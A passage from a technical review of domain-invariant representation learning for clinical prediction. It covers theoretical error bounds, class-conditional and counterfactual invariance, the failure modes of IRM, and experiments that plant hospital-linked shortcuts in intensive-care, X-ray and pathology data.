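If a model is only partly invariant, the lower bound on its error falls by the remaining difference between hospitals in the share of patients it labels as sick. Zhao and Gordon tested this on US census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had a high income. They trained a network with an adversary that tried to identify a person's sex.

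| Adversary's weight | Difference between men and women in share predicted to have a high income | Floor on summed error | Actual summed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.275 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.007 | 0.278 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.360 |

Raising the weight from zero to 5 removed more than four-fifths of the difference and added 0.020 to the summed error. Raising it further to 50 removed almost no more of the difference but added another 0.065. The actual error was far above the theoretical lower bound at every weight, so the bound did not make the increase in error at a weight of 50 unavoidable.

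### A weaker bound and real death rates

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a different bound. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average. It is 0 when they are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they do not overlap. Let d be its square root, d(Y) the distance between the outcomes at the two hospitals and d(Z) the distance between the representations. If d(Y) is at least as large as d(Z), then

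error at A + error at B ≥ ½ (d(Y) − d(Z))²

The proof treats d as a distance in the ordinary sense, so that a direct route is never longer than a detour. One detour from A's true outcomes to B's true outcomes goes through the model's predictions at A and then its predictions at B. The middle leg is at most d(Z), because computing a prediction from z cannot make the hospitals easier to tell apart. Each of the other legs is at most the square root of that hospital's error rate. Therefore

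d(Y) ≤ d(Z) + √(error at A) + √(error at B)

The two square roots together are at most √(2 × summed error), and rearranging gives the bound.

In the 40% and 10% example with full invariance, this bound gives a summed error of at least 0.046, while the elementary one gives 0.30. The ratio between the two bounds is larger for real data. Two intensive care datasets that researchers have used to test models on unseen hospitals have death rates of 15.8% and 5.5%. The divergence between these rates is 0.021, so this bound gives a summed error of at least about 0.010, or one percentage point across both datasets, while the elementary bound gives 0.103. (These figures use base-2 logarithms, as implied by the maximum divergence of 1 that Zhao and colleagues give. Natural logarithms would lower the 0.010 to 0.007.) Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not necessarily the tightest, and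 Zhao and Gordon show that the elementary bound is larger whenever invariance is complete.

Invariance may not reduce accuracy even when death rates differ by 0.103. A rule that predicts survival for everyone is perfectly invariant, and its error rates of 15.8% and 5.5% add up to 21.3 points. The bound matters only for a model that could more than halve that total without invariance. It is much more restrictive for Zech and colleagues' X-rays, where 34.2% of Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of NIH images showed pneumonia. An invariant model there has a summed error of at least 33.0 points, only 2.4 points below the 35.4 of a rule that never predicts pneumonia. The bounds therefore matter only when outcome rates differ widely compared with the errors the model would make without invariance.

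### Error rates and AUROC

Both bounds apply to error rates, but most clinical studies report the AUROC. To see how much the two measures can differ, suppose that hospitals A and B have 100 patients each and an encoder sorts the patients into three groups.

| Group | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 sick | 10 sick |
| Middle | 30 sick | 30 well |
| Low | 60 well | 60 well |

The groups are the same size at both hospitals, so the representation is marginally invariant. Labelling the middle group "sick" gives 30 errors at B, and labelling it "well" gives 30 at A, so either choice exactly meets the floor. But the AUROC within each hospital is 1, because every sick patient is in a higher group than every well one. The AUROC for both hospitals together falls to 0.94, because the middle group mixes A's sick patients with B's well ones.

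The same method works for any model that produces a continuous score. Replacing each score with the patient's percentile at their own hospital gives the scores the same distribution everywhere and leaves each hospital's AUROC unchanged. A network can do something like this at its training hospitals if it can identify them from the data. It cannot do so at a new hospital, because its training data do not include the distribution of scores there. The bounds therefore do not determine whether invariance raises or lowers the external AUROC.

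### Several training hospitals

The elementary argument extends to more hospitals. If an invariant model labels the same share q of patients as sick at every hospital, its error rate at each one is at least the distance between q and that hospital's true share. The sum of these distances is smallest when q is the median of the true shares. With outcome rates of 5%, 10% and 40%, the median is 10%, so the three error rates add up to at least 5 + 0 + 30 = 35 percentage points.

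Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, give a version for the logarithmic loss, averaged over all training patients:

loss ≥ (difference in outcome rates) × H

H is the entropy of hospital membership, a measure of how uncertain it is which hospital a random patient came from. It is 0.69 for two hospitals of equal size and approaches zero if one supplies nearly all the patients. They prove the result for two hospitals and state that it also holds for more. They apply it to domain generalisation, so the trade-off arises between the training hospitals, before the model is used at a new one.

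The three groups above show where the formula comes from. Outcomes in the high and low groups are certain, so those groups add no loss. The middle group contains 30% of all patients, half of them sick, so the best risk to predict for them is 50%, at a loss of 0.69 each. The average loss across all patients is 0.3 × 0.69 = 0.21, which equals the bound. If hospital A supplied 90% of the patients, the best predicted risk for the middle group would be 90% and the average loss would be only 0.10. Predictions would be worse at the smaller hospital, where 30% of patients would be well but have a predicted risk of 90%.

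The theorem assumes that a patient's data fully determine both the outcome and the hospital. Real records determine the outcome only partly, so the extra prediction error from invariance can be smaller. For example, if the record contained no information about the outcome, invariance could not remove any.

Zhao, Dan and colleagues also show that a perfect predictor must keep as much information about the hospital as the outcome itself carries. For two hospitals of equal size with outcome rates of 40% and 10%, that is 0.09 bits out of the 1 bit needed to identify the hospital. Zech and colleagues' classifier identified the hospital almost without error, and nearly all of that ability comes from information a perfect pneumonia model would not need, such as the look of the scanner's images.

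### Matching patients with the same outcome

Class-conditional invariance avoids the floor on error rates, and it also comes with a guarantee. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call the condition generalised label shift. Ordinary label shift assumes that the raw data of patients with the same outcome look alike at both hospitals, whereas the generalised version requires this only of the representation. If it holds, then

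error at A + error at B ≤ 2 × (A's error rate in whichever outcome group the model does worse)

So if a model misclassifies 20% of sick patients and 20% of well patients at hospital A, its error rates at A and B add up to at most 40 percentage points, however common the disease is at B.

If B's records have no outcomes, developers cannot compare its sick patients with A's directly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues reweight A's patients until their mix of outcomes matches B's. Suppose 40% of A's patients are sick, and the model labels 80% of sick patients and 20% of well ones as sick at A. At B, it labels 26% of all patients as sick. If the same rates hold at B and a share p of its patients is sick, then 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.26, so p is 10%. Each sick patient at A then gets a weight of 10/40 = 0.25 and each well patient a weight of 90/60 = 1.5, and the adversary is trained to distinguish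 A's reweighted patients from B's. Developers repeat the estimate as the model improves.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested this on image datasets. When they removed 70% of the training images from half of the categories, reweighting raised DANN's average accuracy by 5.6 to 9.3 points, depending on the dataset. On the original datasets, where categories were fairly balanced, it added 1.2 to 2.7 points. These gains compare the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, which a hospital without outcome data could not identify. In the digit experiments with removed images, DANN's accuracy without reweighting fell after a few rounds of training, because the encoder merged categories that were more common in the target data than in the training data with ones that were less common.

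Matching the reweighted mixture guarantees class-conditional invariance only if the representation already puts sick and well patients in separate regions. The method also needs unlabelled records from the new hospital, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues leave open the case where none are available. Reweighting is easier among the training hospitals, because developers know the outcomes there and can compute the weights by counting.

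Class-conditional invariance still conflicts with calibration when outcome rates differ between hospitals. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) calls this condition equalised odds when it is applied to yes-or-no predictions. It cites a 2017 proof by Alexandra Chouldechova that an imperfect classifier cannot satisfy the condition and also have predictions that mean the same thing in two groups with different outcome rates. The model above labels 80% of the sick and 20% of the well as sick at both hospitals, but 73% of the patients it labels as sick at A are sick, compared with only 31% at B. A hospital has to know its own outcome rate to turn the model's output into a risk.

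*Robust Domain Adaptation* (Bouvier, Very and colleagues, 2020) describes the same conflict. It splits the error at a new hospital into several terms, including one for differences in the distribution of z and one for differences in how z relates to the outcome. Without weighting, both terms can be zero only if the hospitals have equal outcome rates. If the training patients are weighted, both can be zero under label shift, provided that the same z implies the same average outcome at both hospitals. This condition is predictor invariance, the aim of IRM.

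### Matching the wrong patients

Marginal invariance can be unsafe even when hospitals have equal outcome rates. Zhao and colleagues give an example with one measurement. At hospital A, its values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and patients above −½ are sick. At hospital B, they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and patients below 1½ are sick. The rule "sick if the value is between −½ and 1½" classifies every patient at both hospitals correctly.

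Suppose the encoder now adds 1 to every value at A and subtracts 1 from every value at B. The values then run from 0 to 1 at both hospitals, so invariance is perfect, but the sick patients are in the upper half at A and the lower half at B. Any rule based on the new values is wrong about each value at exactly one hospital, so its error rates at the two hospitals add up to 100%. Both lower bounds are still zero, because half of the patients are sick at each hospital.

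If A and B are both training hospitals, the prediction loss prevents the encoder from matching well patients at one to sick patients at the other, because the encoder would then predict known outcomes badly. If the developers lack B's outcomes, training may match B's well patients to A's sick ones, and neither the loss nor the adversary would reveal the error. DANN's theory accounts for this error with a term that is small only if some single predictor does well at both hospitals. In this example, the term was zero in the raw data, and the encoder raised it to its maximum.

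Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, show that the available data are sometimes not enough to tell which invariant model will work at a new hospital. In their example, each patient has two measurements and is sick if the second is positive. The two always have opposite signs at hospital A and the same sign at hospital B. Each measurement has the same distribution at both hospitals and predicts the outcome perfectly at A. A model that uses only the second measurement is right about every patient at B, while one that uses only the first, predicting sickness when it is negative, is wrong about every patient there. Both models are perfectly invariant and have no training error, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge or outcomes from a hospital where the signs do not always differ.

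### When the hospitals already overlap

The failure in this example occurs because hospital A has no patients like those at hospital B. When A does have such patients, and the same findings imply the same risk at both hospitals, Johansson and colleagues argue that invariance is a stricter condition than a model needs. Suppose A treats patients of all ages and B treats mostly older patients. A model trained on enough of A's patients learns the right risk at every age, including the ages common at B. Making the two age distributions look the same would require the encoder to discard or distort age, even though age predicts risk.

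Their bound on the error at a new hospital uses a measure of how many of its patients are of kinds that were rare in training, instead of the distance between distributions. A second term, which developers cannot observe, covers information that the encoder discards. Standard distances can rank hospitals in the opposite order from the first measure. In one of their examples, the MMD is smaller for a pair of hospitals with little overlap than for a pair where the training data cover the new hospital completely.

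The researchers tested the argument by training on handwritten digits 0 to 9 and removing more and more digits from the target data. The training data always covered the target, so ordinary training was a good baseline. DANN's error rose steadily as digits disappeared. But when they froze DANN's representation and fitted a new final step using the target's labels, it did almost as well as a model trained fully on the target data. Adversarial training had mostly moved the digits to the wrong places in the representation without erasing the information about them.

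This fits Sharafutdinov and colleagues' finding that the model trained on MIMIC's varied patients transferred well to Germany. Adding data from more kinds of patients may therefore help more than making hospitals look alike. The argument depends on clinical findings meaning the same thing at both hospitals.

### When removal costs nothing

The accuracy lost by removing hospital identity depends on how the hospital is related to the outcome. Suppose a record consists of c, which reflects the patient's condition, and s, which reflects only local practice, such as the make of the scanner. Removal does not reduce accuracy if hospital practice affects the record but not the outcome. More exactly, c and the outcome y must have the same joint distribution at every hospital, and s must depend only on the hospital. Then s adds no information about y once c is known, and a representation equal to c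 satisfies all three kinds of invariance.

The table compares this with three other cases, assuming that c does not determine the outcome completely.

| How the hospitals differ | c has the same distribution | c has the same distribution given the outcome | c implies the same risk | Lost by dropping s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in how they record patients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| One has more sick patients, but the disease looks the same | No | Yes | No | The local outcome rate |
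| One receives patients with worse recorded findings | No | No | Yes | Nothing |
| One gives better care to similar patients | Yes | No in general | No | The local risk |

Referral can produce either of the middle two cases. If doctors send patients to a specialist hospital because of findings in the record, the record accounts for the extra risk, and a model given c does not need the hospital's identity. An adversary would still reduce accuracy, because it would push the encoder to remove information about how ill the patients are. If doctors refer patients because of something the record leaves out, the hospital's identity is a proxy for the missing information.

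Differences in quality of care are the hardest case. Suppose that among patients with identical findings, 10% die at one hospital and 20% at an equally large one. A model that ignores the hospital has to predict 15% for all of them, which is wrong at both hospitals and limits the accuracy of any such model at known hospitals. Average logarithmic loss rises by only 0.01, from about 0.41 to 0.42, so calibration suffers more than overall loss. At a third hospital, where nobody has measured the quality of care, 15% may still be the best guess.

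In the two cases where dropping s does not reduce accuracy, using s would not improve pooled training either, given enough data, because s does not help to predict the outcome once c is known. A shortcut persists with more data only where s carries information about the outcome beyond c in the training hospitals, and removing it then lowers internal accuracy. Whether that loss is justified depends on whether the information would have been misleading at other hospitals.

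Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, work out which penalty fits which causal structure. A model is counterfactually invariant to some factor Z if changing Z, with everything else held fixed, would never change its prediction. For an X-ray model, Z might be whether the technician used a portable machine. This is a statement about images that nobody took, so developers cannot check it directly, but it implies patterns that they can check:

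- If the outcome causes the findings, as pneumonia causes a shadow, the prediction must be independent of Z among patients with the same outcome.
- If the findings cause the outcome, as low blood pressure can cause death, and a hidden common cause links Z to the outcome, the prediction must be independent of Z among all patients.

The first condition resembles class-conditional invariance and the second resembles marginal invariance. They are generally incompatible, so the wrong choice can fail to remove the dependence or discard too much. In product reviews where the product's category shaped the text, Veitch and colleagues found that the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, which they wanted the model to ignore. The conditional penalty made predictions less sensitive. This suggests using class-conditional penalties for diagnosis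 from images, where disease causes the findings. The choice is less clear for predicting death from blood results and vital signs, since some abnormal values lead to death and others reflect an illness that does.

Veitch and colleagues warn against treating Z, the variable a model should ignore, as the name of the dataset. Every hospital can have both portable and fixed machines, so a model can ignore the machine without ignoring the hospital. In one causal set-up the class-conditional criterion is right for ignoring either one, but they call this essentially a coincidence.

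Under the conditions Veitch and colleagues set, the invariant model that does best in training is also the best invariant model wherever the same causal structure holds. One condition is that the outcome rate stays the same, but outcome rates often differ between hospitals. The best invariant model can also be worse than a model that is not invariant. For example, the time from arrival to first antibiotic may vary with hospital practice and also affect survival. It could help prediction at every hospital, but a model that is invariant to hospital practice has to ignore it. They also prove that the invariant model has the best worst-case performance when the link between hospital practice and the outcome is purely spurious, with no path through the record like the one in this example, but that this is not true in general.

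The patterns that developers can check are also weak evidence of counterfactual invariance. Fawkes (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proves that a model can satisfy them and still be arbitrarily far from invariant. Suppose half of the patients at every hospital have a shadow, and a model predicts "sick" for patients with a shadow on fixed machines and for patients without one on portable machines. It labels half of the patients as sick on either machine, so its predictions are independent of the machine, but switching a patient's machine would always change the prediction. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns don't guarantee invariance, though they found that the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to counterfactual changes in their text data.

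### Why invariant risk minimisation can fail with few hospitals

IRM trains a model to find a representation that implies the same risk at every hospital, so it avoids the floor on error that comes with marginal invariance. But a real sign of disease can fail IRM's condition when outcome rates differ, as does the shadow that implied a 72% risk of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 6% at the NIH. A representation that is the same for every patient would also fail, because the average risks differ. Under label shift, IRM can therefore penalise signs of disease along with shortcuts.

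When outcome rates are equal across hospitals, the problem is the number of training hospitals. Suppose half of the patients at every hospital are sick, and each record contains two shortcuts with the same amount of random noise everywhere. The table gives the difference between the average sick and average well patient on each shortcut.

| | Shortcut 1 | Shortcut 2 | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
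| Training hospital A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Training hospital B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New hospital C | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each shortcut alone implies different risks at A and B, so IRM would reject it. Their sum implies the same risk at both hospitals and improves prediction, so IRM keeps it. At C, the relationship between the sum and risk reverses, so the model ranks patients in the wrong order on this feature. If C had been a training hospital, no weighted sum of the shortcuts would have implied the same risk at all three hospitals, and IRM would have dropped both.

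*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that, for a linear model with no more training hospitals than shortcut dimensions, some predictor uses the shortcuts, satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor. Each training hospital adds a condition the predictor must meet, but each independent shortcut adds a weight that training can adjust to meet the conditions. Zech and colleagues had two training hospitals and Zhang and Li had three, while an X-ray may contain dozens of clues to its origin.

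For non-linear models, the same paper constructs a predictor that nearly satisfies the condition at every training hospital but behaves like a model trained on pooled data at hospitals sufficiently unlike them. The predictor follows the invariant rule only for patients similar to those in the training data. A low penalty in training therefore does not show that a flexible network will ignore shortcuts at hospitals unlike the training ones.

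IRMv1, the version that developers train in practice, can also miss miscalibration that differs between hospitals, because its penalty depends only on whether rescaling all the scores would reduce the loss. Suppose half of the patients at each hospital have a score of 1, a predicted risk of 73%, and half have a score of −1, a predicted risk of 27%. The true risks are 83% and 37% at A, and 63% and 17% at B. The model therefore underestimates every patient's risk by 10 points at A and overestimates it by 10 points at B. But the errors for the high and low scores cancel in the derivative of the loss with respect to the scale, so the penalty is zero at both hospitals.

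Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that even with unlimited data, the practical version of IRM can miss the invariant relationship and do worse in new environments than pooled training. They show this on simple problems modelled on IRM's own motivating examples.

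## Experiments that control how strongly hospital and outcome are linked

Real hospitals differ in many ways at once, so a fall in accuracy at a new one rarely shows which difference caused it. Some researchers therefore build a link between hospital and outcome into the data and control its strength, as Zech and colleagues did by setting the pneumonia rates at two hospitals. By varying the strength, they can find how strong the link must be before stopping the model from using it improves accuracy at new hospitals.

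### Eight training methods with nothing planted

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared pooled training with seven alternatives on clinical data: CORAL, IRM, VREx, GroupDRO, RVP, IGA and MLDG. VREx penalises the variance of the hospitals' losses, and RVP penalises their standard deviation. IGA penalises differences between the hospitals' training gradients, and MLDG simulates the move to a new hospital during training. The study did not test a domain adversary, so its results are only indirect evidence about DANN.

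They used the first 48 hours of 30,680 patients' records from eICU, an American intensive care database, to predict death in hospital. They grouped the hospitals by region, trained on the Midwest, West and Northeast, and tested on the South. For chest X-rays, they trained on datasets from Boston and Stanford and tested on PadChest, from Alicante, Spain. They also trained a local oracle model on the test region's or hospital's own data. For each method, they tried ten random settings, kept the best, and repeated the procedure five times. The table gives the average AUROC on the unmodified data.

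| | Death in intensive care (South) | Eight X-ray labels (PadChest) | Pneumonia only (PadChest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.718 |
| CORAL | 0.870 | 0.855 | 0.756 |
| IRM | 0.870 | 0.857 | 0.711 |
| VREx | 0.873 | 0.846 | 0.719 |
| RVP | 0.866 | 0.847 | 0.727 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.725 |
| IGA | 0.873 | 0.794 | 0.639 |
| MLDG | 0.876 | 0.803 | 0.600 |
| Local oracle | 0.852 | 0.894 | 0.841 |

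In the South, pooled training did at least as well as the local oracle, which was trained on fewer patients, so the other methods had no loss to recover. On the X-rays, pooled training trailed the local oracle by 0.03 for all eight labels and 0.12 for pneumonia, and no method reliably closed either gap. CORAL's gain of 0.038 on pneumonia was smaller than the standard deviation of the pooled result (0.053), and CORAL did slightly worse than pooled training on the eight labels together.

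### Planting a shortcut in patient records

Zhang and colleagues then added a false clue to the intensive care records. They copied each patient's outcome into a new yes-or-no column, the flag, and flipped it for a set share of patients that varied by region. In the South, the flag disagreed with the outcome for 90% of patients, so ranking Southern patients by the flag alone would give an AUROC of 0.10. A model that ignored the flag would score about 0.87 or 0.88, the same as pooled training without the flag.

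| Agreement between flag and outcome in the three training regions | Pooled training | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 90%, 80% | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| 80%, 70%, 60% | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 60%, 50%, 40% | 0.865 | 0.872 |

With the strongest flag, pooled training ranked Southern patients worse than chance, and the best alternative recovered only about a sixth of the loss. With the weakest flag, which was uninformative on average in training, there was almost no loss to recover. The middle row shows that even a fairly weak shortcut can do harm. A flag that is right for 70% of patients has an AUROC of only 0.70, far below that of the real measurements, but pooled training still lost about 0.18 in AUROC when the flag's meaning reversed.

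The column of best results also favors the alternatives, because it selects the best method after testing. IGA was the best of them with both of the stronger flags, but it did much worse than pooled training on the unmodified X-rays. A developer who did not know how strong the shortcut was would have had no good reason to choose IGA.

In another test, the researchers built the shortcut into a real measurement by adding noise to each patient's admission weight. In the training regions, patients who died tended to have higher recorded weights than survivors, and the researchers reversed this pattern in the South. Pooled training scored 0.388 when the size of the effect was fairly similar across the training regions and 0.556 when it differed more. The best alternatives scored 0.440 and 0.655, respectively. More variety between training regions helped every approach, including pooled training,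 because a clue whose strength varies a lot is less dependable during training. When the researchers doubled the average size of the effect, no method exceeded 0.29 in either case.

The third kind of shortcut was the patient's sex. The researchers dropped patients from the data until 80% of men and 5% of women in the Midwest died. The other training regions had the same pattern, but weaker. In the South the pattern was reversed, with 10% of men and 50% of women dying. Pooled training scored 0.766 without the patient's sex as an input and 0.652 with it. The best alternative training method scored 0.782 and 0.657. Leaving out sex raised the pooled model's score by 0.11, while changing the training method raised it by at most 0.02. Hospital identity can seldom be left out this way, because it can be inferred from so many measurements.

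An experiment with coloured digits in the same study shows more clearly when a network relies on a shortcut. The network had to decide whether a digit was below five, and the researchers added errors to the labels so that shape predicted the label for 75% of images. Colour predicted it for 85% of the training images on average, but for only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy fell markedly once they made shape less reliable than colour, and rose once they made colour less reliable than shape. So the effect of a shortcut depends on how reliable it is compared with the real signal. The same shortcut could be harmless when a diagnosis is easy but greatly reduce accuracy when it is hard.

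### Choosing settings without the new hospital

Zhang and colleagues chose the settings behind the results above by testing on held-out patients from the training regions, where the flag still predicts the outcome. Their second procedure for choosing settings used patients from 25 hospitals with no recorded region. They set the flag to agree with the outcome for half of these patients, making it less reliable than in the training regions but more reliable than in the South.

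With the strongest flag, tuning on data from the extra hospitals raised pooled training from 0.305 to 0.678 and the best alternative from 0.400 to 0.733. The gain for pooled training was about four times the gain from switching to the best alternative without the better tuning data. Pooled training improved without a new training objective because some settings produced models that relied less on the flag, and the extra hospitals made it possible to identify them. With the flag that was right for 70% of patients, the gain was only 0.003 for pooled training and 0.031 for the best alternative.

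The researchers had built the extra group to lie between the training regions and the test region, but a real tuning hospital may not. When they planted nothing in the data, tuning on a separate hospital made pooled training slightly worse on all three tasks. On the eight X-ray labels, for example, tuning on NIH images gave 0.845 in Spain, compared with 0.862 from tuning on held-out patients from Boston and Stanford. They recommend tuning on the hospital or hospitals that most resemble the intended site. They also note that a hospital with enough data can train its own model, and such models beat the transferred ones in almost all of their tests. A local model learns the hospital's own shortcuts, so it would transfer badly. Those shortcuts are also why the local oracle reached 0.963 in the South when the flag was present.

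### Varying the penalty weight

A penalty method with a very small λ is effectively pooled training, so methods may perform about equally well in a benchmark only because tuning made the penalties negligible. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used the unmodified intensive care data and varied λ from a value too small to matter to one that strongly enforced invariance. Accuracy in the South was best when the methods reduced to pooled training, and strong penalties lowered it significantly. This is expected when the test region does not really differ from the training regions, because enforcing invariance can then lower accuracy but not improve it.

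A small amount of invariance can help when the test data do differ from the training data. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* on PACS, a non-medical benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained a network on three of the styles and tested it on the fourth. Their penalty compares images of the same category across styles to encourage class-conditional invariance. They also trained a probe to identify the style from the representation within each category.

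| λ | Probe accuracy for the style | Accuracy on the unseen style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

At the best λ, the probe could still identify the style of about nine images in ten. Once the probe's accuracy had fallen close to the chance level of one in three, the network recognised objects little better than by guessing among the seven categories. The last row looks like the collapse that an excessive λ can cause, in which every input gets the same representation. The exact best λ is uncertain because the peak is a gain of 2.5 points on a single split of the data, but the collapse is far too large to be noise.

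How much an invariance penalty reduces accuracy also depends on the number of training sources. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with the CORAL penalty on rotated, coloured digits, dividing a fixed total number of images among 3 to 17 sources with different rotations and colour shortcuts. In the test data, colour was uninformative. With three or five sources, every penalty weight gave an accuracy of about 51%, roughly what guessing between two classes would give. With nine, the weakest penalty reached 72%, close to the 75% ceiling set by errors in the labels. The strongest penalty, 500 times larger, peaked at 68% and fell to 60% with 17 sources, while the weakest still gave 69%. Each extra source adds a distribution for the network to match, and a strong penalty makes it discard any information the new source does not share. Most clinical studies train on two to four hospitals, so the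 results with three or five sources, where the penalty weight made no difference, are more relevant to them.

Bai, Su and Nie (2026), in *CIV-DG*, report a flatter curve and a larger gain. They used Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node slides from five centres, and added an artificial patient group linked to the centre, without changing the diagnoses. Their penalty grows when the model's errors for patients in the same group differ systematically between centres. Accuracy rose with λ up to 1 and then stayed roughly level. With λ = 1, which they chose using only the training hospitals, accuracy on shifted data rose from 88.5% to 93.2%, and accuracy in the worst-scoring group rose from 55.2% to 70.5%.

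Much of this gain may have little to do with hospitals. A control labelled "Random Z", where Z is the researchers' symbol for the hospital, reached 66.9% in the worst-scoring group, keeping about three-quarters of the improvement. The researchers also tested only one strength of the planted link, so the experiment cannot show how strong the link must be for the benefit to appear.

### An adversary against a known shortcut

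Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested an adversary with a gradient reversal layer, though their shortcuts were not hospitals. In one experiment, networks learned to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays. The researchers selected the training images so that a patient's sex alone was enough to diagnose 95% of them correctly. They tested the networks on the dataset's original test images, on a set in which sex and diagnosis were unrelated, and on one in which the link was reversed.

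They compared the adversary with two other remedies. The first, rebalancing, repeats training images with rare combinations of sex and diagnosis, which weakens the link between the two. The second splits the representation into one part that predicts the diagnosis and another that predicts sex, and penalises the mutual information between the parts, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a probe that predicted sex from the representation used for the diagnosis, where chance is 50%.

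| Training | AUROC, original test set | AUROC, link removed | AUROC, link reversed | Probe accuracy for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Adversary | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Adversary and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Mutual information penalty | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

The adversary helped on every test set, but rebalancing alone helped more. Zhao and Gordon's bound on error rates may explain why. In the training data, 95% of one sex and 5% of the other had effusion, so if a network's output is independent of sex, its error rates for the two sexes must add up to at least 90 percentage points. The adversary therefore conflicts with the prediction loss. Rebalancing removes that conflict by making the diagnosis about equally common in both sexes. Even so, adding the adversary to rebalancing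 made the results worse.

Rebalancing also left much more information about sex in the representation than the mutual information penalty did, but the two methods had almost the same AUROC, so the remaining information evidently did little harm. Training with the penalty took 52 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for rebalancing.

The adversary did better in an experiment that more closely resembles a difference between scanners. Müller and Berens applied a filter that imitates acquisition noise to retinal scans, again matching filter to diagnosis in 95% of the training images. On test images with the link reversed, ordinary training scored 0.74, rebalancing 0.90 and the adversary 0.93. On test images without the filter, all the methods scored 0.98 or 0.99, so removing the shortcut did not noticeably lower the scores. The adversary may have done better here because a filter can be separated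 from the anatomy more cleanly than a patient's sex can, but the scores after ordinary training and rebalancing also varied widely between runs.

The researchers then varied how strongly hospital and outcome were linked and used the reversed test set to measure the gain over ordinary training. If the two matched in 50% of images, there would be no link.

- **Retinal scans:** gains began when filter and diagnosis matched in about 90% of training images, and the best methods gained 40 to 50 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) at 98%. The adversary was competitive at 95% but fell behind at 98%.
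- **Chest X-rays:** several methods, including the adversary, already helped at 70% to 85%. The adversary on its own became less effective above 90%.
- **Handwritten digits, with line thickness as the shortcut:** there was no substantial gain up to 85%, and most methods gained 5 to 10 points at 95%.

These thresholds come from a test in which the link is almost completely reversed, which is close to the worst case for a model that uses a shortcut. At a hospital where the link is absent, the gains would be smaller and would probably begin at a higher strength. In the chest X-ray experiment, for example, the adversary's gain at 95% was 18 points with the link reversed and 4 points with it removed.

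### Linking the diagnosis to the centre

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, varied how strongly the diagnosis was linked to the medical centre itself. They tested six pathology foundation models, which are large networks already trained on many tissue slides and used to turn a new slide into features. They left these networks unchanged and trained only a small classifier on their features. They used four cancer datasets, each with slides from two centres, and changed the mix of diagnoses and centres while keeping the number of training slides constant.

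They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when diagnosis and centre are unrelated and 1 when each diagnosis comes from only one centre. If the two diagnoses are equally common and the two centres supply equally many slides, V equals the difference between the centres' outcome rates, so rates of 75% and 25% give 0.5. The 95% match in Müller and Berens's experiments corresponds to a V of 0.9. The test slides came from the same two centres, with no link between centre and diagnosis, so the experiment measures how much a classifier relies on the centre but not how accurate it is at a new one.

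Accuracy fell as V rose from 0 to 1, but by very different amounts across models and datasets. Carretero and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it, which is roughly the average balanced accuracy over all strengths of the link. With the simpler of two classifiers, the best model, CONCH, averaged 85.0 over the four datasets, and the worst, KAIKO, averaged 67.3. CONCH's features also revealed less about the centre than KAIKO's did.

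*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in 20 models on an oesophageal cancer dataset. Models whose features reflected the source more than the biology lost more accuracy as V rose. The rank correlation between this tendency and the accuracy loss was 0.93 for sources in the training data and 0.77 for new sources.

Carretero and colleagues also tried correcting the features with ComBat, which removes each centre's shift and scale. The summary score fell in 34 of 48 combinations of model, classifier and dataset, and the average change over all 48 was a loss of 0.63 points. The effect depended heavily on the dataset. ComBat raised the score in 9 of 12 combinations on the lymph-node dataset CAMELYON16, in one case by 7.8 points, but in only 1 of 12 on the breast cancer dataset TCGA-BRCA, where the largest loss was 8.5 points.

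*Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024) traces such losses to ComBat's assumption that all variation not shared between sites is unwanted, which is wrong when site and outcome are linked. At V = 1, each centre has patients with only one diagnosis, so subtracting each centre's average also removes the average difference between diagnoses. Penalties and adversaries cannot avoid this problem, because the training data contain no cases that would separate the effect of centre from that of diagnosis. Rebalancing also fails, because there are no rare combinations of centre and diagnosis to repeat. Removing hospital information can therefore help most when the link is strong but incomplete.

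### How strong real shortcuts are

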